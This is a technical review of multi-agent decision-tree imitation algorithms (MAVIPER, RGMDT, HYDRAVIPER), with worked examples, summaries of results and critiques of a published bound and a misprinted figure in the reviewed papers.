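In step 5, the most unusual part of MAVIPER, the algorithm adds one level to agent 1's tree, then one level to agent 2's, and so on in rotation until every tree reaches the depth limit. An ordinary tree learner would finish agent 1's tree before starting agent 2's. Rotating keeps any one tree from being finished first and constraining how the others grow.

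Before adding a level to agent i's tree, MAVIPER predicts which action every agent's finished tree will choose at each data point in Dᵢ. For each agent j, it follows the point down j's partial tree to the current leaf, fits a complete temporary tree to the data at that leaf, and uses that tree's output as the prediction. It then counts how many of the N predicted actions match the teachers' actions. It drops the point from Dᵢ if the count is below a threshold, and chooses the new splits using the remaining points.

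Milani and colleagues set the threshold to N − 1 in all their experiments, so a point is kept if at most one tree mispredicts it. The count includes agent i's own tree. Their program stores the temporary trees to avoid fitting a new one for every point, but growing trees this way is still slow, one of the problems HYDRAVIPER later addressed.

Here is one growth step on invented data. Three robots have to cover targets A, B and C, and the team succeeds only if every robot goes where its teacher would send it. Robot 1 observes a single number x, and its tree may contain one test. Robots 2 and 3 have observations of their own, which the table leaves out. D₁ contains six points:

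| x | Robot 1's teacher | Predicted tree 1 | Predicted tree 2 | Predicted tree 3 | Number right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Right | Right | Right | 3 | Kept |
| 2 | B | Wrong | Right | Right | 2 | Kept |
| 3 | A | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Dropped |
| 4 | A | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Dropped |
| 5 | B | Right | Right | Right | 3 | Kept |
| 6 | B | Right | Right | Right | 3 | Kept |

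Robot 1's predicted tree is a single test fitted to all six points. The best split is between 4 and 5, with A below and B above, and it is wrong only at x = 2. With three robots the threshold is 2, so MAVIPER drops the points at 3 and 4. A split between 1 and 2 separates A from B perfectly among the remaining four points and becomes robot 1's actual test.

Robot 1 now disagrees with its teacher at two values of x instead of one, so its fidelity on these points falls from 5/6 to 4/6. But if the other two trees turn out as predicted, all three robots are now right at 1, 2, 5 and 6, whereas with the original split they would have been right only at 1, 5 and 6. The team improves because Robot 1's new errors are at 3 and 4, where the team would have failed anyway, and it is now right at 2, where its mistake was the only one.

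### What dropping points gives up

Predicting that the team will fail at x = 3 and x = 4 makes that failure more likely, because MAVIPER drops those points from the training data. MAVIPER next applies the same count to robot 2's data. Robot 1's new tree is now also wrong at both values, so unless the other predictions have improved, MAVIPER drops those points again, and none of the three trees learns what to do there. The pseudocode never restores a dropped point while the trees are growing, although the next round draws new training sets from the full collection D.

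The count also ignores how much a mistake in each state would matter. The filter discards a state with weight 20 as easily as one with weight 1, so it can undo some of the effect of the weighting. States in which several trees are wrong are probably difficult, and in some of them a mistake will cause a collision. When a task gives partial credit, one robot's correct action can help even if both its teammates choose wrong actions. Cooperative navigation, one of the tasks in the experiments, gives partial credit, since a team that covers one target scores better than a team that covers none.

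Another difficulty is that the filter counts a tree as right when it matches the teacher, which is not quite the same as being good for the team. In the earlier task with two robots and two targets, two trees that cut at 4 are both wrong at x = 5, but the robots swap targets and succeed. With N = 2 the threshold is 1, so the filter drops this harmless point. The pair that cuts at 4 and 6 fails a fifth of the time, but at least one tree is right at every value of x, so the filter drops nothing.

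Larger teams lose more data. If each predicted tree is correct on 80% of the points, independently of the others, at least N − 1 trees are correct on about 90% of the points in a team of three, but only about 58% in a team of seven. Milani and colleagues report no results for other thresholds, so it is unclear how much a more lenient one would help.

The filter can also mislead someone who reads the trees to understand the teachers. Robot 1's finished tree sends it to B at x = 3 because MAVIPER discarded that case, but a reader cannot distinguish this from a rule that the teacher follows.

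### Three particle worlds

Milani and colleagues tested the algorithms in three simulated worlds in which agents move around a plane for 25 steps:

| World | Agents | Task | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical deception | 2 defenders, 1 adversary | The adversary tries to reach the true one of two targets. Only the defenders know which it is. | Defenders: share of episodes in which they cover both targets at once. Adversary: share in which it reaches the true target. |
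| Cooperative navigation | 3 teammates | Cover three targets without colliding | Distance from each target to the nearest agent, summed over the targets (lower is better) |
| Predator-prey | 2 slower predators, 2 faster prey | Predators chase the prey around two obstacles | Number of times predators touch prey (higher is better for predators, lower for prey) |

In physical deception, the defenders try to cover both targets so that their positions don't give away the true one. Predator-prey is the hardest environment for a small tree. Each agent observes 22 or 24 numbers. For the other agents and the obstacles, these mostly give direction but not distance, so a predator can tell that a prey is to its left but not how far away it is. A tree of depth 2 can test at most three of these numbers.

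The teachers were networks trained with MADDPG. For each tree algorithm, Milani and colleagues tried maximum depths of 2, 4 and 6, trained ten times with different random seeds, and evaluated the policies over 100 episodes. The seeds varied only the tree training, so the confidence intervals do not show whether other teachers would be harder to imitate.

Milani and colleagues compared IVIPER and MAVIPER with two simpler algorithms. Imitation DT fits each tree to recordings of the teachers playing, without weighting the data or letting the students play. Fitted Q-Iteration uses a tree to estimate Q-values directly and chooses the action with the highest estimate. It first sorts each observed number into one of ten intervals, and they acknowledge that better intervals might have improved it. The baselines also trained on fewer samples, at most 100,000 for Imitation DT and 30,000 for Fitted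 Q-Iteration, compared with 300,000 for IVIPER and MAVIPER, but extra data had made little difference to either baseline in preliminary runs.

All these experiments measured performance. Milani and colleagues did not report fidelity, and they did not test whether people could follow the trees.

### Results with one tree and with a whole team

When only one agent ran a tree and all the others kept their networks, MAVIPER's performance ratio at depth 6 was above 0.75 in all three worlds. IVIPER's was too, except for the adversary in physical deception. The table summarises the comparisons at the three depths, first for this individual ratio and then for the joint ratio, with the whole team on trees:

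| Team | One agent runs a tree | The whole team runs trees |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | MAVIPER and IVIPER beat both baselines at every depth | MAVIPER beats IVIPER and both baselines at every depth |
| Cooperative navigation | The algorithms perform similarly | MAVIPER is significantly better than all others at every depth. IVIPER is better than Imitation DT only at depth 2. |
| Predators | At depth 2, only MAVIPER comes close to the teachers. At 4 and 6, MAVIPER and IVIPER are similar and beat the baselines. | Both beat the baselines at every depth. MAVIPER is significantly better than IVIPER only at depth 4. |
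| Prey | All algorithms perform similarly | Both beat the baselines at every depth. MAVIPER is significantly better than IVIPER only at depth 2. |

The adversary in physical deception has no teammates. Its trees did about as well when trained with Imitation DT as with IVIPER or MAVIPER, which suggests that its strategy is simple enough to copy from recordings.

In cooperative navigation, MAVIPER's advantage appeared only when all three agents ran trees, probably because two neural teammates could make up for a single tree's errors. In predator-prey, the advantage of growing trees together is much less certain because four of the six comparisons with IVIPER showed no significant difference.

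The paper plots these ratios without printing their values, but the scores in its appendix are enough to calculate the joint ratios at depth 4 for the two worlds with opponents. In each case the opponents are neural networks:

| Team of trees | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Imitation DT | Fitted Q-Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Predators | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
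| Prey | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

For the prey, the ratio in the table is the teachers' score divided by the trees' score, so higher is better there too. The neural defenders covered both targets in 90% of episodes, MAVIPER's trees in 76%, and IVIPER's in 32%. An IVIPER defender therefore works reasonably well beside a neural teammate, at least at depth 6, while two IVIPER defenders at depth 4 fail most of the time. Even MAVIPER's predators lose almost half of their teachers' performance. Milani and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this world to the number of features a small tree would have to include.

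### Other opponents

A team of trees may meet opponents that behave differently from the ones in its training data. Milani and colleagues therefore ran each depth-4 team against opponents from all four tree algorithms and from MADDPG, and averaged the scores:

| Team | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Imitation DT | Fitted Q-Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders, success rate | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
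| Adversary, success rate | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Predators, touches per episode | 2.51 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 0.26 |
| Prey, touches per episode (lower is better) | 1.76 | 2.16 | 2.36 | 2.40 |

The last number differs from the 1.11 in the published summary, which would make Fitted Q-Iteration's prey the best of all. In the appendix's detailed results, those prey average 2.40 and the neural prey average 1.11, so the summary's figure apparently came from the wrong column.

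MAVIPER's defenders lead IVIPER's by 0.44, the largest gap between the two algorithms. Covering two targets depends mainly on the defenders themselves, which helps explain why their success rate only ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 across adversaries. The predators are a better test of how the trees handle different opponents, because they have to react to the prey. MAVIPER's predators touched every type of prey more often than the other trees did. Its prey did best against the three strongest types of predator, but against the two weak types, IVIPER's prey were touched slightly less often on average (1.17 times against 1.32, and 0.30 against 0.46).

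A harsher test is to train an opponent specifically to beat the trees. Milani and colleagues froze each team in physical deception, trained a new neural opponent against it with MADDPG, and measured exploitability, which is how much more the new opponent achieved than the old one. MAVIPER's defenders had the lowest exploitability at all three depths. Among the adversaries, those from Imitation DT did best. A better-trained opponent might find weaknesses that the MADDPG opponents missed.

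### Where the defenders' advantage comes from

In this case, we can inspect the trees for an explanation. Milani and colleagues took depth-4 trees from five of the training runs and measured how much each defender's decisions depended on each feature. In MAVIPER's teams, defender 1 relied mostly on the position of target 2, and defender 2 on the position of target 1. Both of IVIPER's defenders relied mostly on the true target.

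This pattern fits the success rates. Two defenders that both steer by the true target will often leave the other target uncovered, and their gathering around one target shows the adversary where to go. IVIPER can't prevent this, because it trains each defender beside a neural teammate that can cover whichever target the defender leaves. The evidence is still indirect, since feature importance shows which inputs a tree uses but doesn't prove that this division of attention caused the better results.

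Milani and colleagues came closer to identifying the cause with an ablation, which removes one part of an algorithm at a time. At depth 4 in physical deception, they tested MAVIPER without the predictions of the other trees, and then MAVIPER with IVIPER's weights in place of its own. Both versions did worse than the full algorithm, especially when the whole team used trees. The researchers did not test a version that collects its data with teachers in the other roles, so we don't know how much it helps to have all the trees play together. They also ran the ablation only in the world where MAVIPER's advantage was greatest.

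### How much depends on the score

The size of that advantage depends on what counts as a good defence. The defenders' success rate asks whether they cover both targets, but the point of covering them is to keep the adversary away from the true one. The appendix gives both scores for depth-4 trees playing against a neural adversary:

| Defenders | Cover both targets | Adversary reaches the true target |
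|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | 90% | 62% |
| MAVIPER | 76% | 71% |
| IVIPER | 32% | 77% |
| Imitation DT | 26% | 77% |
| Fitted Q-Iteration | 0% | 58% |

MAVIPER's defenders cover both targets more than twice as often as IVIPER's, but the adversary reaches its goal only six percentage points less often. The Fitted Q-Iteration defenders almost never cover both targets, yet the adversary does worst against them. One possible reason is that their movements don't reveal the true target, so the adversary can only guess between the two and is right about half the time.

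The results are similar when measured by the reward that the agents receive in the simulation. MAVIPER's pairs of defenders were significantly better than all others at depths 2 and 4, but at depth 6 they were level with IVIPER and Imitation DT. When only one defender ran a tree, Imitation DT earned the highest reward at depth 6. Milani and colleagues consider the reward misleading here because it depends partly on how well the adversary plays. Their objection is fair if the aim is to measure coordination, but someone who wants to protect a target would care about the adversary too.

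Chen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original paper, repeated two of the worlds in 2025 with newly trained MADDPG teachers and trees of depth 4. They scored the teams by reward, which in cooperative navigation is a penalty for distance and collisions. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs:

| World | Teachers | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Imitation DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
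| Cooperative navigation, penalty (lower is better) | 122.67 ± 1.67 | 144.35 ± 2.12 | 160.87 ± 4.31 | 221.19 ± 8.58 |
| Physical deception, defenders' reward | 8.19 ± 0.50 | 7.74 ± 0.82 | 6.94 ± 0.52 | 6.27 ± 0.43 |

In cooperative navigation, a team of MAVIPER trees incurs a penalty 18% higher than the teachers', compared with 31% higher for IVIPER and 80% higher for Imitation DT. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of episodes available for training and for choosing the best trees. MAVIPER outperformed IVIPER at all six settings, with no overlap in their confidence intervals. IVIPER's clear lead over Imitation DT is harder to reconcile with the 2022 results, where the two performed similarly at depth 4. The later score also counts collisions, which may explain part of the difference.

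In physical deception, however, the intervals for MAVIPER and IVIPER overlap, and Chen and colleagues conclude that neither algorithm is substantially better, given how much chance affects the episodes. MAVIPER's reward was higher than IVIPER's in four of the six settings and lower in two. When training used a tenth of the episodes but choosing the best trees still used the full number, MAVIPER's reward fell to 6.30 and IVIPER's to 6.40.

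## RGMDT: a bound on the return that small trees lose

In *RGMDT* (return-gap-minimising decision tree), Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024) derive an upper bound on the return lost when trees replace the teachers, a bound that IVIPER and MAVIPER lack. They then grow trees that keep one of the quantities in that bound small.

### What the theorem claims

The theorem compares the return J under the teachers' joint policy π* with the return under a team of trees T:

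J(π*) − J(T) ≤ O( √( ε / (log₂(L + 1) − 1) ) · n · Q_max )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J | Average reward per step over a very long run |
| π* | The teachers' joint policy, in which every agent acts on the observations of all agents |
| T | The best team of trees within the size limit |
| L | Largest number of leaves allowed in each tree |
| n | Number of agents |
| ε | Average cosine distance between an observation's action values and the average for its leaf |
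| Q_max | Length of the longest action-value vector |
| O | A constant factor that the theorem does not specify |

An action-value vector lists the Q-values of the available actions for one observation. With several agents, it also has entries for the teammates' possible observations and actions, so it gets longer as the team grows.

The proof assumes a single reward shared by all agents, finitely many observations and actions, balanced trees, and known Q-values for the teachers. For continuous observations, Chen, Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the sums with integrals or samples.

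### Sharing one action within a leaf

Giving every observation in a leaf the same action costs nothing if that action is best for all of them. Otherwise the loss in the leaf is

average of [max Q(o, a)] − max of [average Q(o, a)],

where the averages run over the leaf's observations o and the maxima over the actions a. The first term lets each observation have its own best action, and the second makes them agree on one.

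Take one robot with two actions and four invented observations, all equally common:

| Observation | Q(advance) | Q(wait) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | Advance |
| B | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| C | 2 | 1 | Advance |
| D | 1 | 2 | Wait |

A tree with two leaves loses no return if it groups A with C and B with D. Suppose it instead groups A with B and C with D. In the first leaf, either action earns 7.5 on average, while choosing separately for A and B would earn 10, so the tree loses 2.5. In the second leaf it loses 0.5. Over all four observations, this grouping loses 1.5 on average, a quarter of the 6 that the best actions would earn.

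Choosing leaves is therefore a clustering problem, but ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance gives the wrong clusters here. A is 7.1 away from B and 8.9 away from C, while C is only 1.4 away from D, so Euclidean clustering pairs the two observations with large values and the two with small ones. What matters is which action has the higher value, and the direction of the vector is a better guide to that than its length. RGMDT uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

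D(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A and C point in the same direction, as do B and D, so the cosine distance within each pair is 0. The distance between A and B is 0.2, as is the distance between C and D. Clustering by cosine distance therefore groups A with C and B with D, which loses nothing.

Cosine distance can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at distance 1, but each is only 0.29 from (1, 1), so the route through (1, 1) is shorter. Chen, Mei and colleagues present a lemma that observations under this distance form a metric space, which requires the triangle inequality, but they acknowledge in the proof that it may not hold. The bound does not depend on the inequality.

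Vectors with the same best action can still point in different directions. For example, (10, 0) and (10, 9) both favour the first action, but the distance between them is 0.26, more than the distance between A and B. The clustering may therefore use an extra leaf to separate vectors that have the same best action.

The proof converts distance into lost return by splitting each vector into a part along its leaf's average and a part perpendicular to it. The parts along the average add up to the average and cause no loss. Only the perpendicular parts can make a different action better, and they are short when the angles are small. With the constants kept, this argument bounds the loss per step for a single agent by √(2ε) · Q_max. For the bad grouping above, ε is about 0.051 and Q_max is about 11.2, so the bound is 3.6, compared with an actual loss of 1.5.

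### From clusters to a tree

To grow a tree for one agent, RGMDT works as follows:

1. Draw a sample from the replay buffer, the store of recorded steps used in reinforcement learning.
2. Combine the agent's observations with the most frequent observations of its teammates, and get the Q-values from the teachers' critic.
3. Train a small network to give each observation one of L labels. Its training objective favours equal labels for observations with similar action values, clusters of similar size and clear membership.
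4. Fit a support vector machine, a method that finds the flat boundary separating two groups by the widest margin. This boundary becomes a test in the tree.
5. Repeat the split within each half until the tree has L leaves. Each leaf takes the most common label among its observations.

The labels stand for actions. In a grid world with four labels, they corresponded to moving down, up, right and left.

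Each of these tests compares a weighted sum of all the features with a threshold, whereas each test in Milani and colleagues' trees uses a single feature. The doorway rule "go first if you are nearer" therefore needs only one test, which checks whether own distance minus other distance is less than 0.

But each test can be much harder to read. In a world with 24 features, such as predator-prey, a four-leaf tree of this kind could contain 72 weights and three thresholds, while a four-leaf MAVIPER tree would use at most three features and three thresholds. Comparing the two at equal numbers of leaves therefore favors RGMDT.

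### Growing a team's trees in turn

For a team, RGMDT adds one level to each agent's tree in turn. At the start of the first round, every agent is represented by its teacher. Once agent 1's tree has its first level, that tree replaces agent 1's teacher when RGMDT calculates the other agents' Q-values. In later rounds, RGMDT recalculates the Q-values using every agent's latest tree.

In the doorway example, robot 1's teacher advances because robot 2's teacher gives way. If robot 2's current tree advances instead, RGMDT uses that action when evaluating robot 1's choices, and waiting becomes the best one. MAVIPER would keep the label "advance" and could only give the state less weight or drop it.

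MAVIPER predicts the teammates' finished trees, whereas RGMDT uses the trees as they currently stand. A teammate's one-level tree has two leaves, so it can choose between at most two actions. RGMDT therefore fits its first splits, usually the most important ones, to cruder teammates than the ones deployed.

RGMDT also revises the values for the current step only. The critic still estimates returns as if the teachers took over from the next step, so it underestimates how much return the team loses when a teammate's tree keeps making mistakes. The algorithm does not run the trees to collect new data either. A replay buffer may contain some poor play from early in training, but it is not guaranteed to cover the states that a team of trees would reach. Chen, Mei and colleagues mention resampling as future work.

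### Mazes and a hopping robot

Most of the experiments take place in mazes. In the single-agent versions, the robot has to reach a target within a step limit:

| Maze | Size | Targets | Obstacles | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4 × 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Medium | 8 × 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Hard | 10 × 10 | 2, with different rewards | 2 | 10 |

The baselines were CART and three methods that combine many trees: random forests, extra trees and gradient boosting. All four learned directly from the teacher's observations and actions. With a limit of four leaves, RGMDT completed the hard maze in about five steps, while the baselines often failed to finish in ten. Larger trees, with up to 32 leaves, came close to the teacher's reward.

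In the team experiments, two or three agents had to reach a target at the same time, and the baselines included MAVIPER. RGMDT completed the two-agent task with two leaves per tree and the three-agent task with four, while every baseline failed both. RGMDT's reward came close to the teachers' once each tree had at least four leaves.

These trees are very small, but they suit the tasks. The high-reward target is in a corner, and the agents' observations contain nothing about the target or one another. An agent may need only two directions of movement to reach a corner, and a tree with two leaves can supply both. In Milani and colleagues' predator-prey world, by contrast, each predator has to react to moving prey.

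An ablation in a multi-agent maze gives the clearest evidence for growing the trees in turn:

| Version | Mean reward | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Full RGMDT | 41.95 ± 3.08 | Yes |
| CART instead of support vector machines | 26.16 ± 3.74 | No |
| Gradient boosting instead of support vector machines | 37.76 ± 2.42 | Yes |
| Without clustering by action values | 23.85 ± 2.23 | No |
| Without growing the trees in turn | 16.29 ± 4.72 | No |

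Removing the coordination between trees hurt performance the most. The type of test also matters a lot, so part of RGMDT's advantage over CART in the mazes probably comes from its more complicated tests.

The results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot from the D4RL collection of benchmarks, are harder to interpret. The table gives mean rewards, with standard deviations:

| Algorithm | 80,000 samples, 40 nodes | 80,000 samples, 64 nodes | 800,000 samples, 40 nodes | 800,000 samples, 64 nodes |
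|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGMDT | 567 ± 160 | 777 ± 150 | 467 ± 135 | 459 ± 98 |
| CART | 443 ± 153 | 449 ± 154 | 458 ± 131 | 461 ± 90 |
| Random forest | 346 ± 178 | 453 ± 135 | 456 ± 124 | 490 ± 72 |
| Extra trees | 197 ± 148 | 449 ± 119 | 441 ± 138 | 452 ± 83 |

RGMDT has a clear lead with 80,000 samples and 64 nodes. With ten times as much data, its reward falls by about 40%, and CART and the random forest score slightly higher. Chen, Mei and colleagues report improvements of 69% and 21% with the smaller data set, but the reference point is RGMDT's own results on the larger set, not the baselines. The comparison also leaves out the teacher's reward, so readers can't work out the return gap that the method is meant to minimise.

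In their 2025 review of related work, Chen, Milani and colleagues name IVIPER and MAVIPER as the only multi-agent algorithms based on VIPER, and they do not discuss RGMDT.

### Does a larger tree tighten the bound?

The formula divides ε by a term that grows with the number of leaves, but the paper gives this term in three incompatible forms:

| Place in the paper | Factor that depends on L | At 4 leaves | At 32 leaves |
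|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 1 / √(log₂(L + 1) − 1) | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Proof in the appendix | 1 / (log₂ L + 1) | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Discussion of the experiments | √(log₂ L + 1) | 1.73 | 2.45 |

The third version gets worse as the tree grows. The proof derives a bound proportional to √ε · Q_max for one round of clustering, then divides it by the number of rounds without justification.

A counterexample shows that this division cannot be right in general. Suppose that observations like A and B alternate along a single feature, and that a tree may have half as many leaves as there are observations. At best, half of its leaves contain one observation each and the other half contain three each. The tree then chooses the wrong action for a quarter of the observations and loses 1.25 on average. This loss, ε and Q_max are the same for 4 leaves as for 4,000, but the theorem's bound shrinks towards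 zero as L grows, so it eventually falls below 1.25 whatever the constant.

The proof is based on an earlier paper, *RGMComm* (Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong, 2023), which used the same clustering to design short messages between agents. Its bound, O(√ε · n · Q_max), has no such term. More leaves can still help, because smaller clusters usually have a lower ε.

### What each agent is assumed to know

The proof has another problem for teams because it comes from RGMComm, where every agent receives its teammates' labels as messages. Each RGMDT tree tests only its own agent's observation, but the proof still uses the best joint action for each combination of the teammates' observations, as if every agent knew them.

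Suppose that robot 2 can see which of two doors is open, that robot 1 sees nothing, and that the team earns 1 if robot 1 chooses the open door. Teachers that see both observations always succeed. Robot 2's tree can give each of its two observations a separate leaf, and robot 1 has only one observation, so no leaf mixes different observations. Then ε is 0, and the theorem implies that the trees lose no return. But robot 1 succeeds only half the time, because its tree does not receive robot 2's observation. If robot 2 sent its label, the team would always succeed. The guarantee is therefore plausible for trees that exchange labels, but it fails for the separate trees that RGMDT is meant to produce.

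### How small the cosine distance would have to be

Even without these problems, the bound would be informative only for very similar action values. It limits the loss per step, and losses add up over an episode. With T steps and the constants from the single-agent argument, the limit on the total loss is T · n · √(2ε) · Q_max. If returns lie between 0 and Q_max, a limit above Q_max rules nothing out. The bound therefore becomes informative only when ε is below these values:

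| Agents | Single decision | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.00125 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.00056 |

For three agents over ten steps, the action values in a leaf would typically have to lie within about two degrees of their average. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of Q_max, ε would have to be a hundred times smaller still.

Chen, Mei and colleagues plot the average cosine distance and the return gap for trees with 8, 16 and 32 leaves, and both fall as the trees grow. They take this as confirmation of the theorem. The plots support the idea that grouping similar action values in a leaf loses little return, but the bound is compatible with almost any falling curve because its constant is unspecified.

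### Estimated action values

The theorem uses the true Q-values, but the algorithm uses estimates from a trained critic. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, choosing each leaf's action from the estimates can add up to 2δ to the loss at every step. With δ = 0.5, the added loss can reach 10 over ten steps. Critics also tend to be least accurate for actions the agents rarely tried in training.

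Cosine distance is especially sensitive to errors when the values are small. An error of 1 in each value turns observation C, (2, 1), into D, (1, 2), and reverses the best action. The same error turns A from (10, 5) into (9, 6), which changes its direction much less.

In a test with added clustering noise, RGMDT's mean reward fell from 11.65 without noise to 6.34 at a noise level of 0.4, where it still reached the target. At 0.6 it failed, with a reward of 2.29. Versions that clustered by Euclidean or Manhattan distance (the sum of the differences along each axis) earned only 3.66 and 5.67 even without noise. The cosine distance that RGMDT uses therefore performed best of the three, but the test did not cover critics that are consistently wrong about certain actions.

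A more basic problem is that the printed pseudocode queries the critic only for the actions that the teachers or the current trees choose, while the proof also needs the values of the other actions. If advancing is worth 10 in one state and waiting is worth 10 in another, the clustering can fail to distinguish the two states, even though giving them the same action would reduce the return. Querying the critic for every action would bring an implementation closer to the proof.

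For a particular tree, measuring the loss is more informative than bounding it. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) measures it for single-agent problems, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. On three of its 21 test problems, its search tool DTPAYNT found trees within 1% of the optimum, while an earlier tool, OMDT, had little success improving on a tree with no tests. But even with one agent and a depth of at most 8, both tools usually reached the 20-minute time limit before establishing that no better tree existed.

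## HYDRAVIPER: one shared set of training data for the whole team

Growing trees together takes a lot of computing time. When Chen and colleagues timed MAVIPER on cooperative navigation, it took 21,189 seconds, almost six hours, to produce three trees of depth 4. Their algorithm, HYDRAVIPER, reached practically the same score in 206 seconds. They want training to be fast because they expect people to inspect the trees, correct undesirable behaviour and train again, and because realistic traffic simulators run slowly.

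HYDRAVIPER gives up joint growth and coordinates the trees through their training data:

1. Divide the agents into teams. Agents that cooperate normally form one team, but a large team can be split.
2. Let the teachers play in the first round and the latest trees of all agents in later rounds.
3. Have the teachers label every visited state, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
4. For each team, draw one training set, picking each state with a probability proportional to its team weight.
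5. Fit each agent's tree separately with CART.
6. After M rounds, test the sets of trees and return the best one for each team.

IVIPER and MAVIPER draw a different training set for each agent, but HYDRAVIPER trains all teammates on the same states, so their trees use their few leaves on the same situations. Step 5 treats fitting each tree as an ordinary classification problem, so engineers can replace CART with another learner without changing anything else.

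### The team weight

The weight of a state for team Z is

w_Z(x) = Q̄_Z(x, a*_Z, a*₋Z) − min Q̄_Z(x, a_Z, a*₋Z),

where x stands for the observations of all agents, a*_Z for the actions of the team's teachers and a*₋Z for those of the teachers outside the team. Q̄_Z is the average of the teammates' Q-functions, and the minimum runs over all joint actions a_Z of the team. The weight is therefore the gap between what the team earns if everyone follows the teachers and what it earns if the teammates make the worst possible combination of choices.

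Two invented states for the delivery robots show how this differs from IVIPER's weight. Each robot can advance or wait, and the table gives the team's average Q-value. At the doorway, both teachers wait because a person is walking through. If only one robot advances, it just has to back out, but if both advance, they collide.

| State | Both follow their teachers | One robot errs | Both err | IVIPER's weight for either robot | Team weight |
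|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway, both teachers wait | 7 | 6 | −13 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 − (−13) = 20 |
| Open corridor, both teachers advance | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 8 − 0 = 8 |

IVIPER's weight ranks the corridor above the doorway because it is calculated as if the other robot never errs. The team weight reverses that order. If the two states are equally common, switching from IVIPER's weight to the team weight raises the doorway's expected share of the training set from 20% to 71%. MAVIPER's weight, which averages over the other robot's actions, would also rank the doorway higher, by 10 to 4.

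Which ranking is better depends on how often the robots err together. If each tree is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other, exactly one errs 18% of the time and both err 1% of the time. The expected loss is then 0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.38 at the doorway and 0.18 × 4 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.80 in the corridor, so the corridor deserves more attention. The doorway becomes more important only if each tree errs more than a third of the time, or if the trees tend to err at the same time. VIPER assumes that a student takes the worst action whenever it disagrees with its teacher, and HYDRAVIPER applies the same worst-case assumption to the whole team at once.

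Sharing one training set can also give too little weight to states that matter to only one agent. If the agents barely affect one another, the team weight is close to the average of their individual weights. A state with a weight of 14 for one agent and 0 for six others then gets a team weight of about 2, so the one agent that needs to learn from it trains on it less often.

On the other hand, shared data can lead the trees to make the same mistakes. In the earlier task where two robots have to cover two targets, CART would find the same best threshold for both robots if they train on the same sample, so their mistakes would cancel out, while separate samples could give them different thresholds. But in the task where one robot is the other's backup, identical mistakes are the harmful ones.

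To calculate the weight, HYDRAVIPER needs a critic that can value every joint action of the team, which some teachers lack. The teacher in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* uses proximal policy optimisation, a common training method that provides no such critic, so the paper's VIPER baseline weights each state by the gap between the teacher's scores for its two preferred actions. That gap reflects how strongly one agent prefers its action, but not what happens if a teammate also errs, so it would be a poor substitute for the team weight.

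### More training episodes in later rounds

MAVIPER plays the same number of training episodes in every round. Chen and colleagues consider this wasteful because the early trees are poor and get into situations that the final trees may never reach. HYDRAVIPER therefore saves some of its episodes for later rounds.

After each round it counts the states whose weight is at most a small threshold. In such a state the team's choice hardly matters, and this verdict never changes, since the weights depend only on the teachers' fixed Q-functions. The next round then has just enough episodes to replace these states:

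new episodes = number of unimportant states / steps per episode, rounded up.

If there are several teams, the smallest result applies. Suppose that the teachers play 50 episodes of 25 steps, which gives 1,250 states, and that 16% of them, or 200, are unimportant. The next round has 200/25 = 8 episodes. If 16% of the new states are unimportant too, the total rises to 232, and the round after that has 232/25, or 10 episodes after rounding up. Because the count includes all earlier rounds, the number of episodes keeps growing until it reaches a fixed maximum per round or the budget runs out.

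Under the rule as printed, if every state in the first round is above the threshold, the count is zero, the trees never play, and the training data contain only the teachers' own episodes. DAgger was designed to avoid this situation, so the threshold should be chosen carefully.

### Choosing among a hundred teams of trees

HYDRAVIPER ran for 100 rounds in the experiments, which left 100 sets of trees to choose from. Their scores vary from episode to episode, so a fair choice needs many test episodes, but it makes little sense to keep testing sets that are clearly bad. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. HYDRAVIPER uses a standard solution called UCB (upper confidence bound). It first tests every set a few times and then always tests the set with the highest value of

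mean return + √(c · ln B / n),

where B is the total number of test episodes, n is the number already spent on that set, and c is a constant, normally 4. The second term is a bonus for sets with few tests, whose true quality is still uncertain. With B = 5,000, three invented sets might compare as follows:

| Set | Tests so far | Mean return per step | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −5.8 | 0.58 | −5.22 |
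| B | 18 | −6.2 | 1.38 | −4.82 |
| C | 18 | −8.0 | 1.38 | −6.62 |

UCB tests B next, although A has the better mean. If B's mean stays at −6.2, UCB tests B 18 more times before returning to A. C is so far behind that UCB doesn't test it again for a long time.

UCB theory guarantees that the total return lost during testing grows only with the logarithm of B. In cooperative navigation, this guarantee would require c to be about 220, but 4 worked best in practice. The guarantee also doesn't quite fit the task, because a bad test episode does no harm in a simulator and only the final choice of set matters.

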